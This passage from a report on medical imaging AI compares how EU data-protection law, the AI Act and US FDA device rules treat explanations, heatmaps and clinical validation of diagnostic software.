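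The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. For a credit score, this might mean telling her that she would have passed with €300 more in monthly income. This is harder for an X-ray, because individual pixel values mean nothing to the patient. DeGrave and colleagues' generated X-rays show what an equivalent explanation might look like, but a patient who saw one could not tell which of the changes had mattered.

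This question will not arise for most patients, because a clinician usually makes the final decision. Ankolekar describes a paradox in which human oversight, meant to protect patients, can also weaken their claim to an explanation, since the decision may no longer be solely automated.

Under European data-protection authorities' guidelines, human involvement in a decision must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Article 26 of the AI Act requires much the same of an overseer. A hospital that fully complies with Article 26 will therefore have a stronger argument that Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply and that it does not have to explain the model's logic to the patient.

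An earlier judgment could help patients whose clinicians merely approve the AI's output. In case C-634/21, *SCHUFA Holding*, the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. If a radiologist confirms almost every AI flag within seconds, a patient could argue by analogy that the flag was the decision. Evidence of overreliance would support her argument, but she would also need to know how the radiologist had handled her own image, and perhaps how often he overruled the system. A court might also limit the reasoning to cases like credit scoring, where one company produces the score and another acts on it.

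The patient with the lung nodule would therefore have limited rights to information. She could obtain a copy of her scan and probably of the 87% score, because both are personal data. National law on informed consent would normally oblige her doctor to explain the diagnosis and the treatment options. But if the radiologist had genuinely assessed the scan herself, neither the GDPR nor Article 86 would clearly entitle the patient to learn how the AI produced the score.

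Ankolekar proposes that a useful explanation for patients should state the system's recommendation, its confidence and what that means in practice, its known limitations, and the alternatives. She would judge the explanation by whether patients can answer questions about these points afterwards. From August 2028, hospitals should find much of this information in the instructions that Article 13 requires for new devices. The radiologist could then tell her patient, for example, how often nodules with a score near 87% turn out to be cancer, and that a biopsy could show whether this one is.

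## What United States device regulation and international guidance expect

In the United States, the explanation that comes with medical software can help determine whether the software is regulated as a device. This applies to software that works from a patient's records, but not to software that analyzes medical images.

### The exemption for decision support

In 2016, Congress removed some software for clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts. The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The software's intended purpose must meet all four of these conditions:

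- It does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It is to support a health professional or give her recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It is to let her independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

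Explanations matter for the fourth condition, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the regulator of medical devices, interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance recommends that makers describe in plain language what the software is for, what inputs it uses, and how they developed and tested it. The output should also give the relevant facts about the patient and identify any missing data. In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's record matches the criteria in a practice guideline, so a doctor can look up the guideline and check the match.

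In another example, software uses the patient's record and the radiologist's report to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. Its maker discloses that the algorithm was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but does not disclose which information the software takes from the record, how the cases were distributed across sites and patient groups, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. A doctor therefore cannot review the basis for the recommendation, so the software fails the fourth condition and is a device.

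Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions also fails, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. The FDA notes that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. A robot operator has the same problem if the arm moves before she finishes reading the explanation.

The fourth condition concerns what the software enables a professional to do, and a maker does not have to prove that professionals do it. The guidance says only that some developers may need to test usability. Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study could read the AI's reasons and compare them with the film, yet written reasons made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

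### Why an explanation cannot exempt image analysis

Software that analyses a medical image fails the first condition, and a good explanation cannot make up for this because the software has to meet all four. A chest X-ray classifier is therefore still a device, even if its heatmap is perfectly faithful. The FDA interprets "medical image" broadly to include X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, pathology slides, skin photographs, and even an ordinary photograph if software analyses it for a medical purpose.

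Making the output more tentative does not stop image-analysis software from being a device either. One of the FDA's examples is software that examines an abnormality in an image and lists possible diagnoses in order of priority. The list leaves the choice to the doctor, but the software is still a device because its input is an image. The FDA does not say that it fails the third or fourth condition.

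How the FDA treats software that drafts radiology reports depends partly on whether the software analyzes the image. If software turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a suggested diagnosis, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements, provided that the software meets the other conditions and only one diagnosis is clinically appropriate. If the software also analyzes the image to produce the findings, it remains a regulated device. A vision-language model that writes a report from an X-ray would therefore be regulated, regardless of the quality of its explanations.

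Treating images differently makes some sense, because under the guidance a recommendation should rest on information whose meaning the professional can understand independently. This resembles Cinà and colleagues' distinction between images and health records, but the legal line is cruder. Koh and colleagues' arthritis network would still be a device because it finds its features in an X-ray, even though those features are named and a radiologist can correct them.

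Errors from image analysis can also reach exempt software. The FDA counts a summary of legally marketed detection software's output, such as the number of marks on a scan, as medical information. A second program that used that number to recommend follow-up could qualify for the exemption if it met the other conditions. Its explanation might correctly describe how it used the number, but a doctor would still have to look at the scan to check whether the marks were right.

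### What changed in January 2026

The FDA published the revised guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a 2022 version. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics had argued that the old version imposed conditions not in the statute. The revision moved the limit on time-critical software from the third condition to the fourth. This makes the reason for the limit clearer, because people cannot make an independent decision from a basis they have no time to review. A corrected version on 29 January removed leftover references to time-critical decisions.

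The FDA also relaxed its policy on software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, as National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports. The agency still considers a specific diagnosis or directive to fail the third condition, but it will not enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This could make oversight harder, because a doctor who sees a single recommendation can accept it without comparing it with alternatives.

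The change has little effect on image-based AI. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* found the image condition largely the same in both versions, and the FDA's examples of the relaxed policy exclude software that analyses scans. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) criticises the FDA for making these changes without asking for public comment. The FDA still listed the January guidance as final in September 2026.

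A day after the first revision, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Manufacturers lost a source of advice on gathering clinical evidence, but they must still show the FDA that a device is safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

### When the box is the product

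A box or highlighted area on a medical image can be a device's main output, and therefore what the FDA reviews. The federal regulation on medical image analysers, 21 CFR 892.2070, covers software that marks or highlights parts of a radiology image, or otherwise directs clinicians' attention to them, because they may show an abnormality (FindLaw, 2025). Examples include software for finding breast cancer on mammograms and lung nodules on X-rays.

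The regulation requires makers of this type of device to provide test results showing that it improves readers' performance. The labelling must also describe when the device may fail, such as on poor-quality images or in certain groups of patients.

The FDA's published decision on OsteoDetect, which it authorised in 2018, gives an example of the evidence behind such a display. OsteoDetect draws a box around any fractures it finds near the wrist on X-rays. Its maker, Imagen, tested the software alone on 1,000 X-rays, comparing its results, including where it located fractures, with the judgments of orthopaedic hand surgeons. Imagen also had 24 clinicians read 200 cases with and without the software. With it, their sensitivity rose from about 75% to 80%, and their specificity from about 89% to 91%.

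Imagen tested readers with the display, which is more than many heatmap studies do. The rise in specificity suggests that the boxes did not, on balance, make readers see fractures that were not there. But the study compared the whole product with no software, so it cannot separate the effect of the box from the effect of being told there is a fracture. The overall figures do not show how often readers accepted a wrong box.

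### Information about the device and reasons for one output

Much of what an overseer needs to know is the same for every patient: what the device is for, what data its maker used, how accurate it is for different groups, and when it tends to fail. A heatmap or written reason is about a single output. US guidance recommends providing a great deal of general information about the device and much less about individual outputs.

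*Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the FDA issued in 2024 with Health Canada and the United Kingdom's medicines regulator, includes both kinds under transparency. It defines a device's logic as information about how it reached an output, and explainability as how far someone can explain that logic in a way people understand. It presents sharing the logic as good practice when the information is "available and easily understood". It does not include a condition that the information be faithful, so a fluent explanation that a model wrote after its answer might qualify.

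Other parts of the principles are more useful to an overseer. They recommend disclosing known biases and poorly represented patient groups, and suggest showing on-screen warnings when an input has certain features. With the age-biased model in Jabbour and colleagues' trial, for example, the screen could have warned clinicians about false pneumonia scores whenever a patient was 80 or older. International regulators have since published similar principles, but with less detail on transparency, according to RAPS's *IMDRF publishes AI/ML guiding principles*.

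The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), still a draft in July 2026, gives more detailed recommendations for the whole life of a device, from design to monitoring after sale. It recommends that makers use test data that are independent of the training data, for instance from completely different sites, and report performance by age, sex, race, ethnicity, disease severity, clinical site and imaging equipment. These breakdowns could reveal several of the shortcuts that heatmaps miss, including a dependence on the type of scanner.

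The draft also notes that testing can miss a shortcut present in both the training and test data, such as a ruler in every melanoma photograph.

Subgroup results can also be too uncertain to show whether a device works well in that subgroup. Unless a maker makes a specific claim about a subgroup, the FDA does not expect a study large enough to test performance in it statistically. Suppose a study includes 30 patients over 80 with pneumonia, and the device detects 27 of them. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 73% to 98%. A hospital with many older patients should therefore check the interval, which the FDA's draft guidance recommends reporting, and perhaps test the device on its own patients.

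The draft warns that visualisations explaining individual outputs can increase a user's confidence but could also "significantly mislead users". It recommends that makers validate these visualisations through appropriate testing, but does not specify what testing is appropriate. A maker could use Lago and colleagues' four criteria, though these set no pass marks. The draft also recommends telling the FDA about any heatmap that users can switch on or off and how it might affect their decisions.

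The draft lists greater confidence in the output as one benefit of explanation tools, but some reader studies found that confidence can also rise when the output is wrong.

The table separates legal requirements from recommendations.

| What the maker provides | Status in the United States |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the device is safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to an existing one | Required |
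| Labelling with adequate directions for use | Required |
| Test results showing that readers improve | Required for image analysers under 21 CFR 892.2070; recommended more widely for imaging aids |
| Performance by patient group, site and equipment | Recommended in the draft; some device types have their own binding rules |
| The logic behind an output | Good practice when available |
| A heatmap or written reason | Not generally required |
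| Validation of any explanation the device displays | Recommended in the draft |

The FDA says that telling users about a significant clinical risk, including poor performance in a group of patients, may not be enough to control that risk. A maker that could explain the age-biased model's bias perfectly might still have to retrain the model or exclude older patients from its intended use.

### Validation or explanation

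In *Beware Explanations From AI in Health Care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue that regulators should focus on whether a device is safe and effective instead of requiring explanations. Like Ghassemi and colleagues, they object to post hoc explanations, which they say can give clinicians a false sense of understanding. They recommend clinical trials where appropriate and attention to how people use the device.

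The US rules for image analysers largely follow this approach, because a maker has to show that readers improve but does not have to explain each output. Evidence from clinicians also supports this approach. A reader study can detect harm from a misleading explanation even if nobody knows why it misleads. But a trial's results may not hold at a new hospital, where explanations can still help developers decide what to investigate.

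FUTURE-AI, a consensus guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025), gives explanations a more prominent place, listing explainability as one of six principles alongside fairness, universality, traceability, usability and robustness. It recommends that developers establish with users whether they need explanations and of what kind, and then evaluate the explanations with those users, rather than treat an explanation as valuable in itself. The guideline is voluntary, and agreement among experts is weaker evidence than a trial.

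This narrows the disagreement with Babic and colleagues. A developer following FUTURE-AI might find that radiologists need a box to locate a small fracture, or that a heatmap adds nothing to a well-calibrated probability. If the developer keeps the box, it becomes part of the device, and a trial should include it. The remaining dispute is mainly about devices that perform well without explanations. Babic and colleagues would let regulators approve such devices on their clinical evidence, which US law generally allows.
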